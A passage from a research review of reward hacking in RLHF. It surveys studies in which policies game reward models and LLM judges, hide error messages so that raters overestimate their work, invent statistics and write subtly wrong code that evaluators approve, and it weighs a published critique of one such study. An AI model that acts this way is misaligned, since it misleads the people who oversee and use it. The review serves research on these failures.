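If the two variances are equal, half the predicted gain is real, so more optimization still improves the policy. A fall in the gold score must have another cause. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute it to off-distribution outputs, where a pattern that held in the training data no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, and the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond it.

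Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers calculate that collecting new labels in k rounds during training would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. New labels would therefore reduce the losses that *b* describes, but not the shortfall from ordinary noise. The researchers did not test this experimentally.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for policies whose reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, rather than from a learned reward model. On a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the rubric score went on to reach 72%.

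In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward-model error causes all of the decline, so developers can't use the curves to estimate how much of the gaming in a real system exploits reward-model error rather than human misjudgment. They list this as their main limitation and give the robot hand's fake grasp as an example of what their setup leaves out. The simulation may also understate reward-model error, because the gold reward model and the models trained to imitate it were all GPT-3 models, and a model can probably imitate another from the same family more easily than it can imitate people.

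### Disagreement between reward models

Outside a simulation, researchers have no gold reward model to show when the trained one is wrong. One substitute is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and check where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a version of Gao and colleagues' setup. They trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

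The variance penalty lowers an output's score only when the reward models in the ensemble disagree about it. Suppose one reward model gives an output a score of 4 and the other four give it 0. The average is 0.8 and the variance is 2.56, so subtracting half the variance leaves −0.48, and the policy earns no reward for that output. If all five reward models wrongly give it 0.8, the variance is zero and the score stays at 0.8.

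With best-of-n sampling, using the lowest score and penalizing variance each eliminated overoptimization, even when the researchers reversed 25% of the labels. Averaging the scores did not eliminate it when labels were reversed. With PPO, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which limited the policy's improvement.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used comparisons labeled by people and reached a less hopeful conclusion. The study trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. On ordinary Reddit summaries, the 25 medium-sized models were almost equally accurate, averaging 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs were each used to select the best of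 16 summaries, the selections differed more than half the time. As a policy was trained against one reward model, the 25 models' rankings of its outputs diverged further. Rising disagreement is therefore a useful sign that a policy is exploiting errors peculiar to one reward model.

Some behaviors spread without causing disagreement among the ensemble's members. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected chatbot answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half the policy's answers were lists, and the same happened with three of the ensemble's five members used alone. Summaries doubled in length, but policies rewarded for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer chances for error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

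The researchers call these behaviors reward hacks, but no panel of people judged the results. Raters in other studies have liked lists, so some of the shift may have pleased people. As with Anthropic's pair of reward models, agreement among the members of an ensemble proves little, because they may share an error or have learned the same misjudgment from the labels. Adding members doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that different seeds or models don't guarantee different errors on the outputs that optimization finds.

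### Simulated raters beside real ones

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) checked in *AlpacaFarm* whether artificial raters lead to the same training results as people. They trained policies on comparisons from crowdworkers and from two kinds of simulated rater. One was a pool of 13 raters, made by prompting several language models in different ways, with 25% of the labels reversed at random. The other was GPT-4 with a single prompt, which gave much more consistent answers.

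In the table, variability is how often one label differs from the majority of three others. The third column shows whether heavier optimization eventually lowered the win rate, as judged by the same kind of rater that supplied the labels (without the random reversals). The last column shows how often people preferred the PPO-trained policy to Davinci003, an OpenAI model. They preferred the starting policy to Davinci003 44% of the time.

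| Source of labels | Variability | Overoptimization | Human win rate after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| 13 simulated raters, some labels reversed | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |

The GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). Yet a researcher who used it in place of human raters would have concluded that developers can safely optimize much harder than they can with human labels.

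Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse. Reversing labels seemed to be enough to cause overoptimization, although the effect was strongest when the varied pool of raters was used too. Inconsistent labels can't be the only cause of overoptimization, because Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall with perfectly consistent labels. They also optimized harder, taking the best of up to 60,000 answers, compared with 1,024 in AlpacaFarm.

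This seems to conflict with the idea that random slips give a policy little to exploit, but *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) suggests how both can be true. Its experiments swapped a growing share of the labels in Anthropic's comparisons before training reward models on them. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, which a developer would hardly notice. But as the labels became less informative, the reward models relied more on length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped, at which point the labels contained no information. Random slips by raters thus led to a systematic preference for length in the reward model, which a policy can exploit. A fresh panel would count this preference as reward-model error, even though more consistent raters would have prevented it.

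AlpacaFarm's ranking of training methods transferred well from simulation to people, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when counting only the methods the researchers trained themselves. The policies transferred less well, and the one trained on the noisy simulated raters did no better with people than the policy it started from. AlpacaFarm therefore helps a researcher choose a training method, but people still have to judge the resulting model. It also can't measure human misjudgment, because it has no gold label. Both people and simulated raters preferred longer answers, and choosing the best of 16 answers raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters, but nobody established whether the longer answers were better.

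### A rater who sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite case. The reward model is trained on unlimited comparisons and predicts the rater perfectly. The rater has the right goals and reasons sensibly, but sees only part of what the policy did, such as a log file, and has to guess the rest.

Let G be the true total reward of a sequence of events, and G_obs the total the rater expects after seeing the log. The overestimation error is

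E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G),

and the underestimation error is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Training on this rater's comparisons produces the policy with the highest average G_obs, the one that looks best. Lang and colleagues compare it with the policy that really is best, and define two ways it can go wrong:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does, and the rater overestimates it more.
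- Overjustification means that the policy is worse than the truly best one, but the rater underestimates it less. It gives up real value to make a good impression.

They prove that if the rater sees a fixed log for each sequence of events, and neither policy is best by the other's standard, at least one of these must occur. The policy that looks best has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the policy that is actually best, so its average G_obs − G is higher. Since G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻, either its average E⁺ must be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its average E⁻ must be lower, which is overjustification.

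In the simplest example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also turn off error messages during the CUDA installation. A failure then leaves no trace in the log and subtracts a further point, because the user dislikes hidden failures. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

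The table gives the average total for each policy in two versions of the example. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time, and a rater who sees a silent log thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. In the second, the installation succeeds 10% of the time, and a rater who sees a silent log thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely. Each cell shows the true value first and the rater's estimate second.

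| What the agent does after installing the drivers | 50% success, 50% suspicion | 10% success, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 / −2.0 | 1.0 / −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 / 3.5 | −2.5 / −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 / 4.5 | −3.4 / −2.9 |

In the first version, the best policy logs its errors, but training selects the one that hides them. The true value of a hidden failure is 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. The rater thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried, so they value the silent log at the average of 1 and −5, or −2. This 3-point overestimate occurs half the time, so the average overestimation error is 1.5. The reward model matches the rater's judgments exactly, so the whole 1.5 points are human misjudgment. An openly logged failure is worth −4, so hiding it gets a higher rating as long as the rater puts the probability that a silent log hides a failure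 below 5/6.

In the second version, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a very suspicious rater would take the silent log as evidence of a hidden failure, so training selects an agent that openly attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten. This is called overjustification, and it is harder to detect. The rater correctly values the agent's behavior at −2.5, so anyone checking only the trained policy's outputs would find that the reward model's score and the rater's judgment both match the true value. The rater misjudges the better behavior, which the policy no longer shows. To find this error, a researcher has to use gold labels to compare the trained policy with an alternative, such as the starting model.

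Knowing exactly what the rater believes isn't always enough to find the best policy. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which the learning algorithm took the rater's beliefs into account. It found the best policy in three, once by luck. It failed in the hidden-error example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The rater's choices therefore contain no information about how those two cases differ in value. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes limiting the reward model's input during training to what the rater saw. In theory, the model could then apply what it learned to the full record, including errors that the rater never saw.

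Raters may also lack information about the future. *RLHS* (2025) has simulated raters judge an answer either immediately or after seeing its simulated consequences, and compares both ratings with the true benefit. Training on immediate ratings led to gaming, and the paper proposes ratings made with hindsight as a remedy.

The theorem shows that partial information can cause these failures, but not how often it does in practice. It also assumes that the rater's beliefs are fixed. If raters knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, their estimates would be right on average, and the incentive would disappear. Real raters who learn of hidden failures will grow more suspicious. This isn't a complete remedy, because suspicious raters can also penalize an agent that rightly did nothing, as the second version of the example shows. Showing raters the full record avoids both problems if they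 have time to read it.

### Judges that make their own mistakes

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used a second language model as the judge instead of a trained reward model. The policies attempted grade-school math problems, and the judge assessed each solution without seeing the correct answer. Its verdict was the reward, so the policies could gain only by solving more problems or fooling the judge. Wang also trained the same policies with rewards based on the correct answers.

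The table shows results for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps.

| Source of the reward | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Judge with 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Judge with 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Correct answers | – | 61% → 65% |

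Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but the share of wrong solutions that the largest judge accepted still rose from 22% to about half. In one of these solutions, the policy correctly calculated that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

The run with correct answers is the retraining test that most studies of real raters lack. In a larger test on 500 problems, it raised accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The policy could therefore have improved, and the judges' mistakes explain why it didn't. A smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, showed no clear gain even with correct answers. Without testing it on correct answers, researchers might have blamed the judges for its lack of progress too.

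Even when the correct answers are known, a rise in accuracy can overstate how much a policy has learned. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of randomly sampled solutions rose by 23 points in the first 50 steps, but accuracy barely changed when the policy always chose its most likely next word. Training had mostly made the policy's random samples more like the answers it already gave when choosing the most likely words.

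*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to simulating both reward-model error and rater misjudgment. The researchers used a large language model as the gold-standard judge, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. Policies trained against judges that don't reason before answering scored poorly with the gold-standard judge, as reward-model error would predict. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored highly with it by learning to write what the researchers call adversarial outputs, which also scored well on a popular benchmark that uses a strong language model as its judge. The reasoning judges agreed more closely with the gold-standard judge, and the policies exploited mistakes that the judges shared, which the gold-standard scores therefore could not reveal.

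Researchers can test whether a model is exploiting the simulated judge. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), a language model looked for ways to exploit systems of rules, and a simulator determined what each plan would achieve. The researchers showed the model 441 pairs of plans, one successful and one not, and asked which the simulator would score higher. The model couldn't reliably tell, which they take as evidence that it hadn't found its exploits simply by exploiting the simulator's preferences. This evidence is weak, because training can reinforce a trick that the model can't recognize when asked. In a more direct check, people reviewed 64 of the simulator's interpretations of plans, with two people per interpretation, and 90% of their verdicts judged the interpretation reasonable.

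None of these studies varies the two errors independently, although the software-installation example would make this easy. Researchers could train reward models on few or many comparisons, from raters who see either only the log or the full record, and count hidden failures in each of the four combinations. If having few comparisons and only the log caused more failures than the two separate effects added together, the errors would be reinforcing each other. Fixing either one would then also remove the extra failures caused by the combination.

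## Human verdicts checked against known correct answers

When researchers know the right answer to every question, they can count how often people approve a wrong answer and check whether training makes this more common. Wen and colleagues did this in 2024 with reading questions and programming problems. Their study is among the best-known evidence that RLHF can teach a model to mislead people, but it is disputed. Other researchers later examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the texts that the questions were about.

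### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept only that answer and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice.

The programming problems came from the APPS benchmark. They have an average of 34 tests each, and each test feeds the program an input and checks its output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

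Wen and colleagues trained the reading policy twice, each time with a different reward model. They trained the task-specific reward model on 8,525 human judgments of answers and arguments, which Khan and colleagues had collected for a study of debates between AI models. They trained the general reward model on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the replies of two chatbots.

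The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule instead. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, those that the starting model's programs passed most often. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs in a similar way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, which is close to the correlation between two people (0.63) and higher than that between people and the gold label (0.49).

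Wen and colleagues trained both 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. A new panel then judged the results. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 freelancers through Upwork and kept 35 after a trial round. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students and dropped those who were careless or appeared to paste in answers from ChatGPT.

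The evaluators judged outputs from the policy before and after training, on 250 questions per task. They didn't know which version had written an output, and nobody saw the same question twice. They had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage available, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. Each verdict was a level of confidence from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

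### More approval without more correct answers

In the table, the error rate is how often an evaluator's verdict differed from the gold label. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
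| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. It fell by 1.8 points for the general reward model, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that cites the result as a real-world demonstration of what a flawed reward can do.

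The approval figures understate how much worse the evaluators' judgments became, because the two kinds of error partly cancel in the approval rate. That rate equals the share of outputs that are correct, plus the share that are wrong but approved, minus the share that are correct but rejected. The error rate is the sum of the last two shares. If correctness stayed the same, the task-specific figures imply that wrong-but-approved answers rose by (15.6 + 6.0)/2, or 10.8 points, and correct-but-rejected answers by (15.6 − 6.0)/2, or 4.8 points. The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% was higher than a coin toss would give. By the same calculation, almost the whole increase in programming errors came from wrong programs that evaluators approved.

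Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Without this restriction, the rate could rise even if no wrong answer became more convincing. Suppose a policy starts with 100 wrong answers, and people approve 20% of the 60 with obvious mistakes and 70% of the 40 with subtle ones. The false positive rate is 40%. If training corrects 40 of the answers with obvious mistakes and changes nothing else, the rate among the remaining 60 wrong answers is 53%, so the policy looks more misleading even though it has improved. On the 60 questions it got wrong both times, the rate is 53% before and after training, which correctly shows no change.

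This comparison is especially clean for the reading task. Each question has only two choices, so a policy that is wrong before and after training must have given the same wrong answer, and only the argument has changed. Wrong programs, however, can be wrong to different degrees, and one with fewer bugs is harder to recognize as wrong. In the published examples, some of the trained policy's wrong programs pass more of the benchmark's tests than the starting model's, and others pass fewer.

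The restriction leaves a fairly small sample. Wen and colleagues chose 250 questions, including 100 that both versions answered correctly and 100 that both answered incorrectly, so each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions. If the verdicts were independent, the standard error of a change would be about 7 points, well below the increases of 18 to 24 points.

### Whether the evaluators were to blame

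The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one, and 90% in programming, so the averages don't reflect just a few gullible evaluators. Paired tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result is the weakest because there were only ten evaluators.

In programming, the evaluators also don't seem to have put less effort into the trained policy's outputs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Time spent is less informative for reading, because evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions and might have needed longer for one than the other. They might also have caught more errors with more time.

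The evaluators missed different things in different tasks. In the reading task, the policy invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant to the answer it was supposed to support, and the policy could begin by defending one choice and end by defending the other. After training, it argued for the same choice throughout. In a question about open-access publishing, the trained policy supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics about economic benefits, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

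One programming problem was to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in line. Tickets cost 25 rubles, and each customer has a single bill of 25, 50 or 100. The starting model's program read the previous two customers' bills without checking that there were two previous customers. An evaluator saw that this could crash and rejected the program. The trained policy's program included this check, so it had no obvious mistake. The evaluator wrote five tests and approved the program after it passed them all, but the program was wrong.

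The trained policy's wrong programs also tended to be harder to read, with more complex logic and fewer helper functions (small named pieces that a reader can check one at a time). In one pair of programs, an evaluator found the starting model's error inside a helper function. The trained policy's program had nested loops and conditions but no helper functions, and it passed every test the evaluator wrote. It passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the program the evaluator had rejected passed 58.3%. None of the evaluators' tests had been part of training, so the policy had learned something general about the kind of test people write.

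### Training on the correct answers

Wen and colleagues also ran a replacement test of the kind described earlier, training policies directly on the gold label. The reading policy earned reward only for choosing the correct answer, and the programming policy only for passing all the tests.

Evaluators judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose this time, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than with the original rewards. In programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. In reading, they often said they were unsure because the policy's arguments weren't convincing.

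The run with gold labels shows that the training code could produce a better policy and that optimization alone didn't make wrong outputs much more convincing, so the original rewards must have contributed. But it can't show whether the reward model or human misjudgment was responsible, because gold labels remove both errors at once. Separating them would take another run with a reward that exactly matched the evaluators' verdicts.

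In the reading task, using the gold label also made the reward depend only on which answer the policy chose, so writing a better argument, honest or otherwise, did not increase the reward. That alone could explain why the arguments were less persuasive.

Training a model to give correct answers can also make its outputs harder to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was valid. They reliably told good solutions from bad ones at the start of the model's training, but were slower and less accurate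 on solutions from later in training. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

No reward model or human rater influenced that training, so the extra errors can't come from a policy learning to exploit either one. A rise in human error after training is therefore weak evidence of gaming by itself. Wen and colleagues' result is stronger evidence, at least for programming, because they compared it with a gold-label run, which made evaluators better calibrated on that task.

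In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues trained a policy to write wrong solutions that a much smaller model would accept, then retrained the smaller model to reject them, and repeated this for several rounds. The wrong solutions became subtler, and people got worse at spotting them. So solutions that fool a model can also fool people who had no part in training. However, the human results come from a pilot study that the researchers consider potentially flawed, and the policy was rewarded for being wrong, unlike in ordinary RLHF.

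### Reward models that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference, 2026) that Wen and colleagues' training setup was unrealistic. They reran the study's reading experiment with the general reward model and the original code. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat. But their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

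Chandna and colleagues looked for the reason and found two problems. First, both reward models received the question, the two choices and the policy's argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can't check a quotation or a claim about the story, so it can only score whether an argument sounds right.

The second problem was that the code cut the passage off after a few hundred tokens, so the policy received very little of it. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient for 88.6% of training examples and 86.4% of validation examples. These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgment, though with the full text it picked the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

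Wen and colleagues' policy usually couldn't find the answer in the text, and it earned no extra reward for an answer that the text supported. Given these two problems, it is unsurprising that its accuracy stayed flat and that it fabricated evidence. Its final accuracy was about 50%, the score someone would get by always answering A on a balanced two-choice test.

The original paper doesn't discuss either choice. An appendix table omits the passage from the listed inputs of both the reward model and the policy, even though the policy received part of it. Even a careful reader could hardly have worked out from the table what each model received.

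Chandna and colleagues then replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and gave the whole story to the policy and the reward model. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward and accuracy rose together.

To find out how much the full text mattered, the researchers went back to giving the policy shortened passages and the reward model no story, while keeping the other changes.

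| Setup | Text available | Reward up, accuracy down? | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original instructions | Policy sees the beginning, reward model sees none | Yes | About 50% |
| Llama 3.1, new instructions | Both see the whole story | No | 72% |
| Llama 3.1, new instructions | Policy sees the beginning, reward model sees none | No | Little better than chance |

The difference between the last two rows shows that access to the text was necessary for the large gain in accuracy. But the last row also conflicts with the critique's summary, where Chandna and colleagues say the gaming was entirely due to the missing text. If so, the gaming should have come back when they took the text away, and it didn't. The newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to stop accuracy from falling. They acknowledge that they didn't separate these two changes, but argue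 that the original result is fragile whichever one was responsible.

The new instructions describe a tool that checks each quotation against the story and marks whether it matches. If those marks were still there in the last run, they gave the reward model some evidence about the story even without the text, so it could have given invented quotations lower scores.

"No gaming" also has a narrow meaning in this table. Chandna and colleagues counted gaming only when reward rose and accuracy fell. That definition would miss Wen and colleagues' main finding, that approval rose while accuracy stayed roughly flat. A policy whose reward rises while it keeps guessing could still be learning to argue more persuasively for its guesses, so we can't conclude that the arguments in the last run were harmless without showing them to people.

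Nobody has done that. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or the training with the task-specific reward model. They expect the same problem with that reward model, since it had also been trained without the story. They cite their limited computing budget as one reason for not running more experiments. Each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days. They object that this experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people, but they don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to do so.

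### The reply

Wen's team answered that they had limited the information on purpose to imitate flawed supervision, since people with limited time can't check a long article against every answer a model gives. Earlier studies of how people supervise AI models had also used judges who couldn't read the full passage. The team defended the shortened inputs by saying that popular training software cuts texts off in the same way and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They still described the behavior as unintended because they had never prompted the policy to deceive anyone or directly rewarded deception, but they accepted that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

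The point about time is reasonable, but a reward model without the passage is a poor imitation of a person with three minutes and the passage, who can search for a quotation and notice that it isn't there. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the debate study, whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model, had a tool for verifying quotations and sometimes heard an opposing argument. The reward model had neither. The original paper had also presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, in contrast to studies that use rewards designed to be exploited. Deliberately restricting a reward model is legitimate, but readers should know about the restriction before they generalize from the result.

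### Which error produced the misleading answers

The dispute is about the training setup, and a flaw there would not change the human verdicts. Evaluators who could read the passage approved 70% of the trained policy's wrong answers, compared with 47% on the same questions before training. Those verdicts directly measure human misjudgment, and the simulated studies have no comparable measurement.

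In the reading task, a reward model that lacked the evidence it needed selected the misleading arguments. The judges in the debate study might well have rejected an argument built on an invented quotation, and if so, a high score for it is reward-model error. That error would have trained the policy to write such arguments, and the evaluators would then have mistakenly approved them. Someone who examined only the finished outputs would attribute the gap between approval and correctness to the evaluators and miss the reward model's part in creating it.

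A perfect imitation of the evaluators would have rewarded these arguments more than the starting model's clumsy ones, since the evaluators approved them more often. But it might have rewarded correct answers even more, and a policy that could read the whole story might then have learned to give those instead. The published figures are not enough to determine whether this would have happened.

The gold-label run suggests that the bug that hid evidence from the reward model mattered more than the one that hid it from the policy. If that run used the same shortened passages, as it probably did, the policy became more accurate despite them, perhaps by learning which of two choices tends to be correct. It did not become more accurate when the reward came from a reward model that couldn't see the story.

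The case for human misjudgment is stronger in programming, where the policy exploited a weakness that the reward and the evaluators shared. The reward came from a rule rather than a learned reward model that could make mistakes, and the rule copied the evaluators' habit of running a couple of simple tests. The evaluators then used their own tests and missed the same kind of bug as the rule.

Chandna and colleagues found that the code for this task also shortened inputs, cutting off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they ran no new training to test this. If the gold-label run had the same limits, they didn't stop evaluators from becoming better calibrated there. The short output limit may explain some of the unreadable programs, but it probably doesn't explain most of the misplaced approval.

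To resolve the reading result, researchers could train a reward model on the verdicts of people who had three minutes and the full passage, and give both the reward model and the policy that same passage. A fresh panel would then judge the policy's outputs under the same time limit. If the false positive rate still rose sharply, the reward model's missing evidence could no longer explain the increase.

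### Other studies with known answers

Later work mostly uses one half of this design. *RLHS* took its gold label from a table of product facts that the chatbot could see and the shopper couldn't. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without a required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $500 when that product cost $400 scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot told a shopper who wanted an 8K television that two of the options were 8K when neither was.

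The shoppers were simulated, so the falling score doesn't measure human misjudgment. The researchers also ran a study with real participants, who were more satisfied and made better purchases with the chatbots trained on ratings given in hindsight. This supports using hindsight ratings but is less informative about how real raters would have shaped the original training.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the text itself. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common in a shopping task, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). A count of misleading phrases can't show how many people the outputs fooled. That would require a panel of people whose verdicts could be checked against the facts.

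*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) includes a human panel but no training comparison. High school graduates judged an AI model's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct verdicts. There were five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers. The acceptance rates below follow from the paper's reported precision and recall.

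| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The table only partly supports this. Seeing the model's reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2. Each rate is based on about 100 verdicts, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of around 7 points, and none of the changes for wrong answers can be clearly distinguished from chance.

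The first row is the most useful for interpreting studies of trained policies. People who couldn't solve the problems accepted 53% of wrong answers shown without an explanation, and did little better than guessing overall. A false positive rate of 50% or more after training is therefore evidence that a policy has learned to mislead people only if the same kind of people, judging the same kind of output, had a lower rate before training.

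## Re-judging the same outputs with experts, more time or assistance

Most of what a chatbot writes can't be checked against an answer key. A researcher who suspects that raters misjudged some outputs can have the same outputs judged again, either by experts or by people given more time, better sources or a list of possible flaws. If approval falls, the first raters probably misjudged them. Steady approval means either that the outputs are good or that the new judges missed the same flaws.

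A second look can also lower approval for other reasons. People who are told to look for flaws may become stricter, and raters improve with practice. Between two rounds of fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the accuracy of unassisted raters from the same pool rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. A re-judging study therefore needs a control group that judges the same outputs at the same time without the added expertise, time or assistance. It should also include some good outputs, to see whether the new judges wrongly reject them, and some with planted flaws, to see how many the judges miss.

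### Lists of possible flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people write summaries of long passages, some honest and some with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. A language model summarized the same passages. Other people then listed every fault they could find in the summaries, and in half the reviews they also saw eight critiques from the same model.

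Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% with them (±5 points each). They criticized 54% of the model's own summaries without help and 78% with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. This suggests that unassisted reviewers overrated the model's summaries.

The reviewers might have accepted whatever criticism they were offered. To check, the people who had planted the flaws judged the reviewers' criticisms, though only for the misleading summaries. They considered 71% valid when the reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't. Some of the drop in ratings for the model's summaries may come from pickiness, since minor criticisms increased the most.

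Even with help, reviewers missed more than half the planted flaws, so a review that finds no flaws is weak evidence that a summary is good. If half of a set of summaries have such a flaw and reviewers never object to a sound one, a summary that passes still has a 42% chance of being flawed after an unassisted review and a 35% chance after an assisted one. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could identify some bad answers but not explain what was wrong with them.

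McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried the method on real training data. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, they trained a model called CriticGPT to point out problems in code. It caught many more planted bugs than contractors from the pool that labeled data for ChatGPT. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

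The researchers then ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases said the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

This is some of the most direct evidence of human misjudgment in the data behind a deployed chatbot, but the two percentages aren't fully comparable. The critic had chosen the answers in the first group, so that group probably contained more bad answers. A cleaner test would have another contractor re-judge the same answers without seeing the critique.

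The critic's critiques also contained many more imaginary or trivial problems than the contractors' own, and those that contractors wrote with the critic's help fell in between. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. If a reviewer believes a false report and rejects good code, a researcher will wrongly count the original approval as a misjudgment. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new biases while removing some human ones, and that consistent biases in the labels could make the trained policy worse.

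### Hearing the other side

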